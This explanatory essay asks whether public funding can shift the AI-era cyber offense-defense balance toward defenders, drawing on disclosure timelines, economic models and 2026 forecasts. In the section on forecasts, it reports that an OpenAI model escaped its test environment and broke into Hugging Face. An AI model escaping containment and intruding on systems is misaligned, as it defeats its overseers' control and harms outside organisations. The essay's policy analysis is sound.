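# Can public funding tilt the AI cyber offense-defense balance toward defenders?

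## Software flaws, patches and what the offense-defense balance means

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not want, such as hand over private files. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes one. For most of computing's history, few people had the skill to find serious flaws, and this scarcity protected a great deal of software that nobody had examined closely. AI systems have largely ended that scarcity. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites a report by an AI company's red team, the staff who test a product by attacking it. The team reported that the company's model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when directed to do so.

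Attackers and defenders can both use such systems, so cheaper discovery does not by itself favor either. Governments can try to help defenders by paying for defensive AI, patching or safer software. Whether that can work depends on where defenders lose time between a flaw's discovery and its repair, and on what counts as an advantage. The usual term for which side has the advantage, the offense-defense balance, comes from the study of war.

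### From discovery to repair

In this invented example, two volunteers look after a small open-source library, a piece of ready-made code that anyone may read, copy and build into a product. Its only function is to open compressed files. The volunteers are its maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, often without pay. A phone maker and a company that sells patient-record systems to hospitals both use the library. For nine years the library has mishandled a certain kind of damaged file, and nobody has noticed.

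A flaw is a zero-day until a patch exists for it. An undiscovered flaw helps nobody, but the search for flaws favors attackers. As Murphy and Stone (2025) explain in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, while the defender has to find them all. A program that stays the same has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could in principle find every one. But real programs rarely stay the same, and Murphy and Stone point out that even a repair can introduce a new flaw.

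Attackers have the greatest advantage when a criminal finds the flaw first, because the maintainers don't know there is anything to fix and the criminal can use it until somebody notices. Analysts measure time-to-exploit from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, so in this case it is negative.

Suppose instead that a security researcher with an AI tool finds the flaw on March 1. She could publish it at once without warning anyone, which specialists call full disclosure, or settle the matter privately with the maintainers and tell no one else. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) treats both as older habits and describes coordinated disclosure as today's standard practice. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, sometimes through a go-between, and the vendor has a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release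 a patch before the details become public. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, attaches its terms to each report it files. If a fix reaches users within 90 days, the report becomes public 30 days after the fix; if not, it becomes public at the deadline.

The researcher writes to the maintainers on March 3. The defenders are ahead for now, but only while the flaw stays secret and nobody else finds it, which is less safe to assume now that many people can point similar tools at the same code. The message also has to reach the right person safely. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) stresses that disclosing a new flaw requires trusted channels, because a leak would give the details to unwanted readers.

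The maintainers then triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. This takes the two volunteers three weeks because they have day jobs and many other reports to check, some of them wrong. Sistany argues that the work that follows a recorded finding has replaced discovery as the bottleneck. After triage, the maintainers have to write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking the products that depend on the library. They release it on May 10, 68 days after the report.

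Vendors usually release a fix before they disclose a flaw. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructed the timelines of roughly 310 flaws. In about 78 percent of them, the vendor released a fix first and disclosed the flaw an average of 17 days later. In seven cases the vendor disclosed the flaw first, and the fix followed an average of 40 days later.

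Once the patch is released, the flaw becomes an n-day, meaning it is public and patched but still open on every system that has not installed the patch. Defenders can now close the hole, and attackers learn that everyone still running the old version has it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), which oversees the security of US civilian government networks, warned that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, quotes research on how the advantage shifts around a patch. Attackers are well ahead before the patch exists, and defenders regain momentum in the first push to install it. When that push fades, attackers recover a long-term advantage on the machines that remain unpatched.

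Part of the delay is outside the control of the people at risk. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, distinguishes the "patch gap", in which users have not yet installed an available update, from an "upstream patch gap", in which a fix exists but the companies that build the component into their products have not yet passed it on. In the invented case, the record-system company ships its update on September 1. The hospital then has to test it and find a night to restart the system, and it finishes on November 10. Patch latency, the time from the fix's release to its installation, is 184 days, and for the first 114 of them the hospital had nothing to install.

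Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 to shorten the upstream gap. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the name of the vendor or project, the affected product and the deadline, so that downstream companies know a fix is on its way. Willis concedes that this may draw attention to unfixed bugs, but the notice contains no technical detail, and he does not expect it to materially help attackers.

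### When attacks become known

Suppose a criminal gang first uses the flaw on June 20, 41 days after the patch. If somebody sees the attack and reports it, the flaw may enter the KEV catalog, CISA's public list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing. The flaw must have an identifier in the CVE system, the common numbering scheme for public vulnerabilities. There must also be reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. A failed attempt counts as an attack, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for vulnerable systems and researchers' demonstrations do not.

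CISA's list of exploited flaws has grown quickly. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*, it held 1,484 flaws at the end of 2025, 245 of them added that year. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, a tracker that copies CISA's data, counted 1,814 on December 5, 2026, about 330 more in eleven months. The rise could be due to more flaws being exploited or to better detection. An entry also doesn't show how many victims there were, since one attempt is enough to put a flaw on the list.

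Until this year, a CISA directive gave US federal agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw in the KEV catalog. Under a new directive, issued on June 10, 2026, the deadline depends on KEV status, whether the public can reach the system, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the most dangerous combinations carry a three-day limit, and that agencies must also check those systems for intruders, because a patch rarely removes someone who is already inside. Agencies have until about December 7 to meet the new timelines in every case. Denis Calderone, the chief technology officer of a security firm, questioned who would make sure agencies assess risk properly after deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff.

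The hospital in the example is not a federal agency and has no such deadline. It is open to a known, active attack for 143 days, from June 20 to November 10.

### What the balance measures

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used the offense-defense balance to help explain why countries that want only to be safe so often alarm one another. He described the balance as how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it. He split this into the questions of how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether the side that strikes first gains by doing so. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the gain from striking first should be treated separately. They defined the balance as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on its own forces.

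Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, illustrate such ratios with an example from Sean Lynn-Jones. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. They note that this figure rests on two assumptions. The first is that the ratio stays the same as budgets grow, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, but it may not. The second is that victory is certain above a threshold, whereas a cyberattack may succeed partly or only some of the time.

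The same arithmetic applies to the hospital. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on security, and a gang must spend $50,000 to have an even chance of breaking in and extorting money. The gang then needs 5 cents for each dollar of defense. The rows below use invented figures to show how different kinds of public help might change that ratio. Total defense spending includes the public's share.

| Situation | Total defense spending | Gang's cost for an even chance | Attack cost per defense dollar |
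|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | 5 cents |
| A grant doubles the hospital's budget | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | 5 cents |
| Public research produces a better patching tool | $1,100,000 | $220,000 | 20 cents |
| The gang gets an equally useful tool | $1,100,000 | $55,000 | 5 cents |

The grant makes the hospital safer, which may be reason enough to pay it, but it leaves the balance unchanged because the public has bought more defense at the old price. The patching tool shifts the balance toward defenders because the gang must now spend four times as much to overcome each dollar of defense. If the same technology helps the gang to the same degree, that gain disappears. Some proposals therefore call for differential funding, which is public money aimed at technology that helps defenders more than attackers.

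Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the fraction, so a larger number means an easier attack. They divide the defender's spending by the smallest attack budget that reaches a chosen level of expected success. With that level set at one half, the hospital's ratio starts at 20 and falls to 5 with the patching tool. They also offer a companion measure, which is how often an attack succeeds at a fixed spending ratio. A gang that spends one dollar for every twenty of defense gets in half the time before the tool arrives and might get in one time in ten afterward. Neither measure has to stay constant as budgets grow, and in their model rising investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

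For the same reason, they prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, specific to particular actors with a particular aim. A gang that wants money from any hospital can move on to a weaker one if the first proves difficult, but a foreign intelligence service that wants one patient's records cannot, and it may be willing to spend far more than $220,000. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, reached a similar view. It found no single answer to whether AI would make offense or defense dominant in cyberspace, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals and ways to reach them.

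The number of targets matters as much as who they are. Healey sorts cyber conflict into five frames, from the defense of a single system to the contest between all attackers and all defenders on the internet. In the widest frame, an attacker can spread one investment over many victims. If the gang pays $200,000 for an exploit that works on a thousand hospitals, the exploit costs $200 per hospital, however much each hospital spends on its own defenses. Healey proposes that defenders do the same by paying for defenses that protect many systems at once. A patch to the shared library is one such defense, provided the hospitals install it.

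Murphy and Stone object that reasoning about the offense-defense balance assumes that organizations feel the risk and can respond to it in time, when many do neither. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A tool that makes defense easier relative to attack does little for a company that will not use it.

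### What would count as a tilt

To tilt the balance toward defenders, a public program would have to raise what attackers must spend to succeed without raising defenders' total spending, public money included, or reduce the number of successful attacks while both sides' spending stays the same. Finding more flaws does not by itself do either. The researcher's discovery in March did not raise the gang's costs in June, because the hospital did not have the patch.

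Nobody can see attackers' finances, so any test of whether the advantage is moving toward defenders has to rely on indirect signs. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) lists several. Zero-days should become more expensive. Attackers should have to give up easy methods, such as stolen passwords, for harder ones, and old flaws should no longer work year after year. Eventually there should be fewer incidents and smaller losses.

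Many of these signs are ambiguous on their own. Google counted 97 zero-days in use in 2023, over 50% more than the year before, and Healey and Jain ask whether that means defenders were doing better or worse. The average time attackers took to exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain find this encouraging, perhaps a sign that quicker patching had forced attackers to hurry, but it could equally mean that attackers had become faster, which would be bad for defenders. In 2021, Healey had raised a similar doubt about the shrinking time companies took to notice intruders, since ransomware victims learn of an attack when their files are locked and payment is demanded. By 2025, he and Jain could report that the improvement held after controlling for ransomware. They trust a trend more when sources with separate data agree on it, which is also a sensible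 rule for judging a public program.

By their reading, which predates the AI models of 2026, indicators of attackers' methods and software quality had mostly improved, but harm had not clearly fallen. Incidents and typical losses were far higher than in 2008, though total ransomware revenue dropped 35 percent in 2024. Since 2008, the largest companies have become about a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely.

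## The view that cheap flaw-finding favors defenders in the end

Many people who expect AI to help attackers in the short term expect it to help defenders in the long run. They reason that a program contains only so many flaws, so if defenders can find and repair nearly all of them, attackers will have little left to use. Chauvin writes in the 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that once defenders have found everything, "attackers will be left with an empty zero-day arsenal." Garfinkel and Dafoe reached much the same result in a simple model seven years earlier, and they also explained why defenders should expect to lose ground first.

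### Why more searching helps attackers first

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions to estimate a likely outcome from the two sides' efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe write theirs as E[S] = F(A, D), where A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success, which might be measured in territory, money or usable flaws. They call the measure that was 20 for the invented hospital the ratio-for-success. It is D divided by the smallest A that gives the chosen level of success.

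The ratio depends on D, so the balance can change simply because both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border achieves little because the attacker goes around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. They suggest that this is why France's Maginot Line failed in 1940. It did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost.

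They call the early phase gap exploitation and the later one defensive saturation. In one version of their ground invasion model, the defender spreads its force evenly across ten points along a front. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through, and can fit at most one unit there. When each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it faces a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. When each side has two or three units, 1.2 get through. When each has five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker still can't fit more than one.

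In the software version, the "defender" is everyone who wants the flaws fixed, and the attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If the software has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them on average, the number of zero-days the attacker can expect is:

F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of those that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. On average, the attacker then knows of 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender has missed, which matches the formula when both sides put in 100p units of effort.

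| Share each side finds | Attacker finds | Defender has found these too | Attacker's zero-days | Attacker effort needed for one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 | 100 |

The attacker's stock starts at 9 when each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, peaks when each finds half, and returns to 9 when each finds 90 percent, so by this measure the defender is better off only beyond that point. The last column looks better for defenders, since the effort an attacker needs to get one zero-day rises at every step. But in the middle of the range, the defender must put in far more effort to cause that rise. At 50 percent, the defender has put in 50 units of effort and the attacker needs 2 units per zero-day, a ratio of 25, compared with 9 at the start.

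Early searching does little for defenders because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. When each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, only one in ten of the defender's discoveries takes a flaw away from the attacker. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that more searching would do little to reduce attackers' supply of flaws, because attackers were unlikely to have found the ones defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this conclusion at low levels of effort but not at high ones, because when each side finds 90 percent of the flaws, nine in ten of the defender's discoveries take one away from the attacker.

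The same pattern does not appear in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Interceptors sometimes miss, so if both sides double their fire, twice as many missiles get through. The ship never reaches saturation because it can't fill the sky with interceptors. A software defender might reach it, because software has a finite number of flaws and a flaw that both sides have found no longer counts as a zero-day.

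Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools like an increase in investment by both sides, so automation first helps attackers and then, if it goes far enough, helps defenders. If tools let defenders find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear, "the picture would seem to decisively favor defense." They also expect that highly optimized tools might lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searchers' varied methods do. If both sides always found identical sets of flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days, whatever the value of p. Greater overlap would favor the defender at every stage, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

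### What the model takes for granted

Garfinkel and Dafoe explicitly assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. They tested several changes, including related discoveries and diminishing returns, and the basic pattern held.

The assumption about new flaws matters more in practice, since programmers keep changing their code. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that defenders of AI systems can eventually close off a fixed set of attacks if repairs work and last, but that some attack may always remain open if the set keeps growing. For ordinary software, this would mean that defenders have to keep searching and that they win only if they fix flaws faster than programmers add them.

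The model also assumes that every flaw is repaired on every affected machine as soon as the defender finds it. But in the invented hospital example, the repair came more than eight months after the researcher's report.

If defenders repair only a share f of the flaws they find, and attackers can use the rest if they find them too, the attacker holds 100 × p × (1 − f × p) usable flaws. If defenders repair four out of five, the attacker's stock rises from about 9 at 10 percent discovery to a peak of about 31, and it is still 20 when both sides find everything. If they repair only half, the stock keeps rising to 50. Complete discovery leaves defenders better off than 10 percent discovery only if they repair at least about 91 percent of what they find.

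*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) identifies discovery and patching capacity as separate bottlenecks. In its model, flaws arrive over time and wait in a queue for limited repair capacity, and while a flaw waits, the attackers already using it draw in others. Funding only discovery could lengthen the queue, and attackers may also learn from the patches. So cheap discovery favors defenders in the end only if repair also gets cheaper and faster.

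### The forecasts of 2026

Chauvin reviewed one AI model's hacking skills with the research group Epoch AI before he wrote his forecast, and his reasoning resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's. He argues that until recently both sides were "sparse sampling." Skilled labor was scarce, so each side examined a small part of the world's code and their discoveries rarely overlapped, as in the top row of the table. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it, did not change this. It takes a lot of work to set up, and many critical projects still have little of their code covered on OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source software.

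AI needs much less preparation. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model looked for flaws in a large body of released code. Chauvin takes this as evidence that discovery is becoming dense for the first time. He estimates that the model, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If he is right, too few old flaws remain there for any later model to find as many. He reasons that nobody had searched most of this code before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone reading the right lines. He makes exceptions for a few kinds of flaw, such as weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. He says his estimate is a guess, and the best test is for stronger models to search the same code again.

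In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if both sides found 70 to 80 percent of the flaws, the attacker would be left with 16 to 21 out of 100. That is past the peak but still about twice the starting level of 9. If defenders found 75 percent while attackers were still at 10 percent, the attacker would have only two or three. The value of a search like Glasswing therefore depends partly on whether defenders get the tools first. Chauvin adds that two sides using the same AI model on the same code would probably find many of the same flaws, which would leave the attacker with even fewer. But attackers can reduce this overlap, and they already concentrate on code that they know fuzzing has not covered.

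Even so, Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult. Much of what AI now finds is in software that people already use, so each fix leaves a publicly known flaw, or n-day, on every machine that is slow to install it. Some devices almost never get updates, and others can't be updated. AI has also become good at writing exploits, which he thinks will mostly favor attackers as long as there are good flaws to exploit. About 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 were rated "critical", roughly 17 times the number that CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog that year. Chauvin attributes this gap mostly to attackers' lack of time, and AI could remove that limit.

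There is little sign so far that the gap has closed. By 0dayNews' count, the KEV catalog has grown faster in 2026 than in 2025, but by hundreds of entries rather than thousands. But the catalog includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it would tend to understate a sudden rise.

The rough period would end as developers began to run the same searches before release. Flaws caught then need no public patch for users to install. But Chauvin is optimistic only about flaws and the exploits built on them. He thinks AI will also make it much cheaper to break into live networks, including those of small organizations that used to yield too little money to be worth the effort. He thinks this strongly favors attackers, and says it might raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, even after defenders respond.

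The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by a US scientific advisory body, predicts a similar sequence for different reasons. AI can easily reduce attackers' tasks, such as finding flaws and tricking people, to fewer and faster steps. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to coordinate teams and install patches without breaking the systems they protect. Over a longer period, AI could let defenders test, watch and repair their systems continuously. This would work better the more a defender can see of its own systems, an advantage that an outsider would find hard to copy.

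The experts forecast this shift only "provided that sustained investment and coordination occur," and they make no formal recommendations. They also note that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend, so the long-term part of their forecast rests more on judgment than on data.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity scholar at Georgia Tech, reaches a similar view by looking at what happens after a break-in. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that AI is weak at the creativity and deception attackers need but good at detecting intruders, as defenders must. His example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The model took about 17,600 actions in four days, and this lack of subtlety helped Hugging Face, which was using its own AI agents, catch it quickly. Maschmeyer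 expects attackers to benefit while defenders are slow to adopt such tools, and defenders to gain a lasting advantage after that.

The part about AI's weaknesses may not hold for long, because models are changing quickly. The Hugging Face case also supports only part of the argument, since the model did get in. Maschmeyer's account of who gains is more persuasive. Large organizations have the most data to train defensive systems, while small and medium-sized companies, which already struggle with ordinary threats, will probably be the most attractive targets. A long-term advantage for defenders could therefore leave out many smaller companies.

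### The case for public money

None of these forecasts gives a date for the better period, although Chauvin names the years he expects to be worst. The argument for public funding is that governments could make that period start sooner or make the years before it less dangerous. Paul England, a co-author of the National Academies' consultation, told Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that the central task is to "shorten the interval between these two regimes."

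Markets may not do this without help, because secure shared software is a public good. One person's use leaves no less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Suppose it would cost $200,000 to search the invented file-opening library thoroughly and fix the flaws found, and that this would spare each of a thousand hospitals $1,000 in expected losses, or $1 million in total. No hospital will pay $200,000 to save $1,000, and each does best if somebody else pays. The library's two volunteers can't collect the money either, because anyone can copy their code for free.

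The National Academies' experts draw a similar lesson from the early internet, when companies competed on what their products could do and addressed security later. Nadya Bliss, another co-author, says that without the right incentives, security "will continue to receive less attention than capability deployment." The remedies that eventually helped included reporting rules, better development practices and cyber insurance. This history therefore supports changing incentives in general more than it supports public spending in particular.

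The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues that the United States underinvests in cyber defense and that attackers will probably dominate in the short term unless Congress and AI developers change course. It cites an estimate that cybercrime cost the country $452.3 billion in 2024, but the estimate doesn't measure how much of that harm a given program could prevent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that the balance depends partly on choices, including those about research funding, and gives an example of a problem that money might help solve. Hospitals, power companies and others that depend on reliable systems hesitate to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, while attackers don't have to wait for such checks.

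The effect of public funding depends heavily on what it buys. The table applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, with 100 flaws and immediate repair, to several things a public program might achieve.

| Result of the program | Attackers find | Defenders find | Attackers' zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| A better search tool that both sides get | 30% | 30% | 21 |
| The same tool, but only for defenders | 10% | 30% | 7 |
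| An excellent tool that both sides get | 95% | 95% | 5 |
| An excellent tool for defenders, a good one for attackers | 50% | 90% | 5 |

A program that funds a moderately better search tool and releases it to everyone could more than double the attackers' stock of flaws. It might still be worthwhile if it reached 95 percent quickly, or if defenders got the tool some time before attackers did, as differential access aims to ensure. Raising only the defenders' share helps at every stage.

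### Speeding up the defensive side

This preference for advancing one side's technology is older than AI flaw-finding. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests that the earliest case may come from ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking cities impractical. He credits the modern idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked how the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies might change its risks.

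Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders, regulators and companies. They suggest delaying technologies that increase a particular risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Clean energy is their model, since it curbs the harm from fossil fuels without requiring people to give up power. They favor three kinds of technology:

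- Safety technologies change a risky technology so that it does less harm. An AI model that refuses to help with attacks is an example from software.
- Defensive technologies protect against the harm, as automatic patching does.
- Substitutes do the same job with less risk. A programming language that prevents a whole class of mistakes can replace one that allows them.

A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the argument under a new name.

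Sandberg explains why influencing timing may work better than prohibition. He found that past attempts to ban technologies tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight, the incentives to have it are strong, and many parties are involved. AI flaw-finding looks much more like the technologies that are hard to ban. The National Academies' experts similarly expect limits on access to the best models to provide some extra time but not to last.

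Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they conclude that both are "sometimes viable." The effects of flaw-finding tools are hard to foresee, because in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the same kind of tool harms defenders at 30 percent and helps them at 95 percent. Software that tests and installs patches more clearly favors defenders, since attackers have less use for it.

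Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, popularized the idea among technologists under the name d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he credits the Oxford researchers' paper and argues that people have to choose the direction of technology deliberately, because "maximize profit" will not lead to the right one. He writes that solar panels became cheap because companies and governments funded the research for decades. He includes computer security among the fields that deserve such effort, and he admits that some technologies are hard to label as offensive or defensive and may shift from one to the other over time.

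But his support for government programs has limits. A year later, *d/acc* (2025) argued for defensive technology that does not give central authorities more power. A program in that spirit would pay for open tools and stronger shared code that anyone can use. Openness helps with repairs, because everyone who uses the shared code benefits. With search tools, it brings back the risk in the second row of the table, because attackers can download them too.

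Buterin also reports that the most compelling objection he heard to d/acc came from people worried about AI safety. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, they said, there may not be time to build all the good defenses, so governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work. A funding program for cyber defense has the same problem, with less time. If Chauvin is right about 2026 and 2027, a program that takes five years to produce its tools would deliver them after the years when defenders need them most.

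## The view that attackers gain more because fixes arrive late

Chauvin and the National Academies' experts treat slow patching as a problem for the next few years, but other researchers think it could decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. AI can speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches, but a hospital still has to test each patch and find a night to restart its systems. Attackers have no equally slow step, so equal progress on both sides could leave attackers ahead.

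### The race to install a patch

Lohn and Jackson (2022) tested this idea with a simple model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. The model starts when a flaw becomes public and combines three delays, which they estimated from historical records. They also explained the model for policymakers in a plain-language report of the same name.

The model covers patch-writing time only for the 22 percent of flaws that have no patch at disclosure. Half of those get a patch within about ten days, though some wait for months. Installation is slower, with only half of the affected machines patched 100 days after a patch is released. Attackers have a working exploit for half of all flaws within 50 days, and some flaws never get one.

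A machine is open to attack if it lacks the patch and an exploit exists, so the model multiplies the two probabilities. The share of open machines peaks at 41 percent on day 55, when about 78 percent of machines lack the patch and exploits exist for about 52 percent of flaws. The share then falls slowly as owners install the patch, and 8.5 percent of machines are still open after a year.

Lohn and Jackson then changed one delay at a time to imitate progress in AI. Their equations give these results for day 100:

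| What changes | Machines open to attack on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Developers write patches instantly | 31% |
| Owners install patches five times faster | 10% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Both sides write instantly | 50% |
| Attackers write instantly, owners install five times faster | 15% |

Writing patches instantly helps only a little, and 78 percent of flaws already have a patch at disclosure. Faster installation cuts exposure to about a quarter. If AI makes writing both exploits and patches instant, attackers gain because people still take time to install the patches. Lohn and Jackson therefore recommend prioritizing patch installation over patch writing, including better ways of testing patches, since many administrators delay updates for fear of breaking something.

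The ranking of the percentages is more reliable than their exact values. The installation data date from 2015, and the model assumes that the delays are independent, although a flaw that is easy to exploit may also be easy to patch. For the rows with instant exploits, the model also assumes that attackers write an exploit for every flaw. In practice they ignore most flaws, so 60 percent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

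Still, instant exploits are much less hypothetical than they were in 2022. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* cites a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, took control of its first real system in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites a tracker that puts the average gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack at less than a day, counting only flaws that attackers used.

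### The organizations that patch last

Lohn and Jackson's installation curve is an average over fast and slow organizations. Murphy and Stone focus on the slow ones, which they call trailing-edge organizations. These rely on old software, have few security staff and put off installing patches. Some are small firms, but others are large and well known.

Many weak targets have escaped serious harm so far, and Murphy and Stone think this has little to do with their defenses. Skilled attackers were scarce, and each attack needed human work at many steps, so most weak targets weren't worth the trouble. Some criminals also feared arrest. AI weakens these protections. It can carry out more of an attack by itself and coach people who lack the skills, and it leaves fewer traces of the personal habits that help investigators identify a culprit. An unpatched server can therefore become more dangerous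 to its owner even if the server itself hasn't changed.

The two main cases for this view come from 2017. Two months after Microsoft released a patch, the WannaCry attack locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. That same spring, the credit agency Equifax received a warning about a critical flaw and began patching at once, but staff missed one old application. Attackers got in two months later and took the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax's internal auditors had told it years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had done neither in time.

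In both cases the patch existed well before the attack. Murphy and Stone write that, for most systems, the speed of producing fixes is not the bottleneck. They cite Project Zero's figure that vendors fixed 96.9 percent of its reported flaws before the disclosure deadline, including extensions. But Project Zero often deals with large companies that have paid security teams, and volunteer maintainers with a backlog of reports may be much slower.

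Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders too. A tool that automatically lists a company's software would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application, and AI review should reduce mistakes in new code. They expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their own networks. But most code in use today was written before AI review was available, and each company has to fit new tools to its own unusual systems. A company that waits for an attack before investing may also have to compete with every other victim for the same few specialists.

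Their August 2025 prediction of a surge in attacks on such organizations is hard to check because the KEV catalog doesn't count victims.

### The cost of searching everything

Searching thoroughly for flaws may also become too expensive for defenders. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report, starts from the view that AI has so far helped defenders on balance. Older automated tools cost almost nothing to run, so a defender could use them on every system. The most capable AI models cost money each time they run, and often do better when run for longer. The defender's bill then grows with the amount of software it has to protect, while an attacker can limit its spending by searching only a small part of that software.

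Suppose a thorough search of one program with the best available model costs $10,000, and the hypothetical hospital uses 200 programs. Searching them all would cost $2 million, twice the hospital's yearly security budget. A gang could search three of them for $30,000.

Falling prices help the hospital less than they seem to. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers still launch their best models at tens of dollars per million output tokens (the small chunks of text a model writes). A year later, the hospital could run the old search for $200,000, but the gang could be using a newer model. The gang would gain only if the newer model found flaws the old one missed. Withers expects it would, because he thinks complex software has an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws.

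This argument is weakest for shared software. The hospital doesn't have to search its 200 programs alone, because a vendor can search a product once for every customer. If a thousand hospitals used the same programs, the $2 million would come to $2,000 per hospital. Rising costs matter more for custom software with a single owner and for open-source projects with nobody to pay for the search. Withers himself limits the point to motivated attackers with plenty of money, and says it depends on how much results improve with extra spending.

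His point about reliability applies more widely, because an attacker whose AI fails can try again, while a defender whose automatic patch fails may shut down its own business. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Withers expects attackers to use AI to turn new patches into exploits before users install them, which will push defenders toward patching in real time and risk more such failures.

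Withers also worries about AI that carries out a whole attack without human help. Sophisticated operations now take months of preparation, which limits how many late patches an attacker can exploit. He focuses mostly on the possibility that attackers will gain, "not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger," but because such a shift would do great damage to national security.

### An advantage older than AI

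The idea that attackers have the upper hand long predates AI. Healey traces the advantage to the internet's design, which put keeping the network available ahead of security. In 1991, the US National Research Council described the advantage as "heavily to the attacker." Healey found that most of the reasons given then still applied thirty years and trillions of dollars later.

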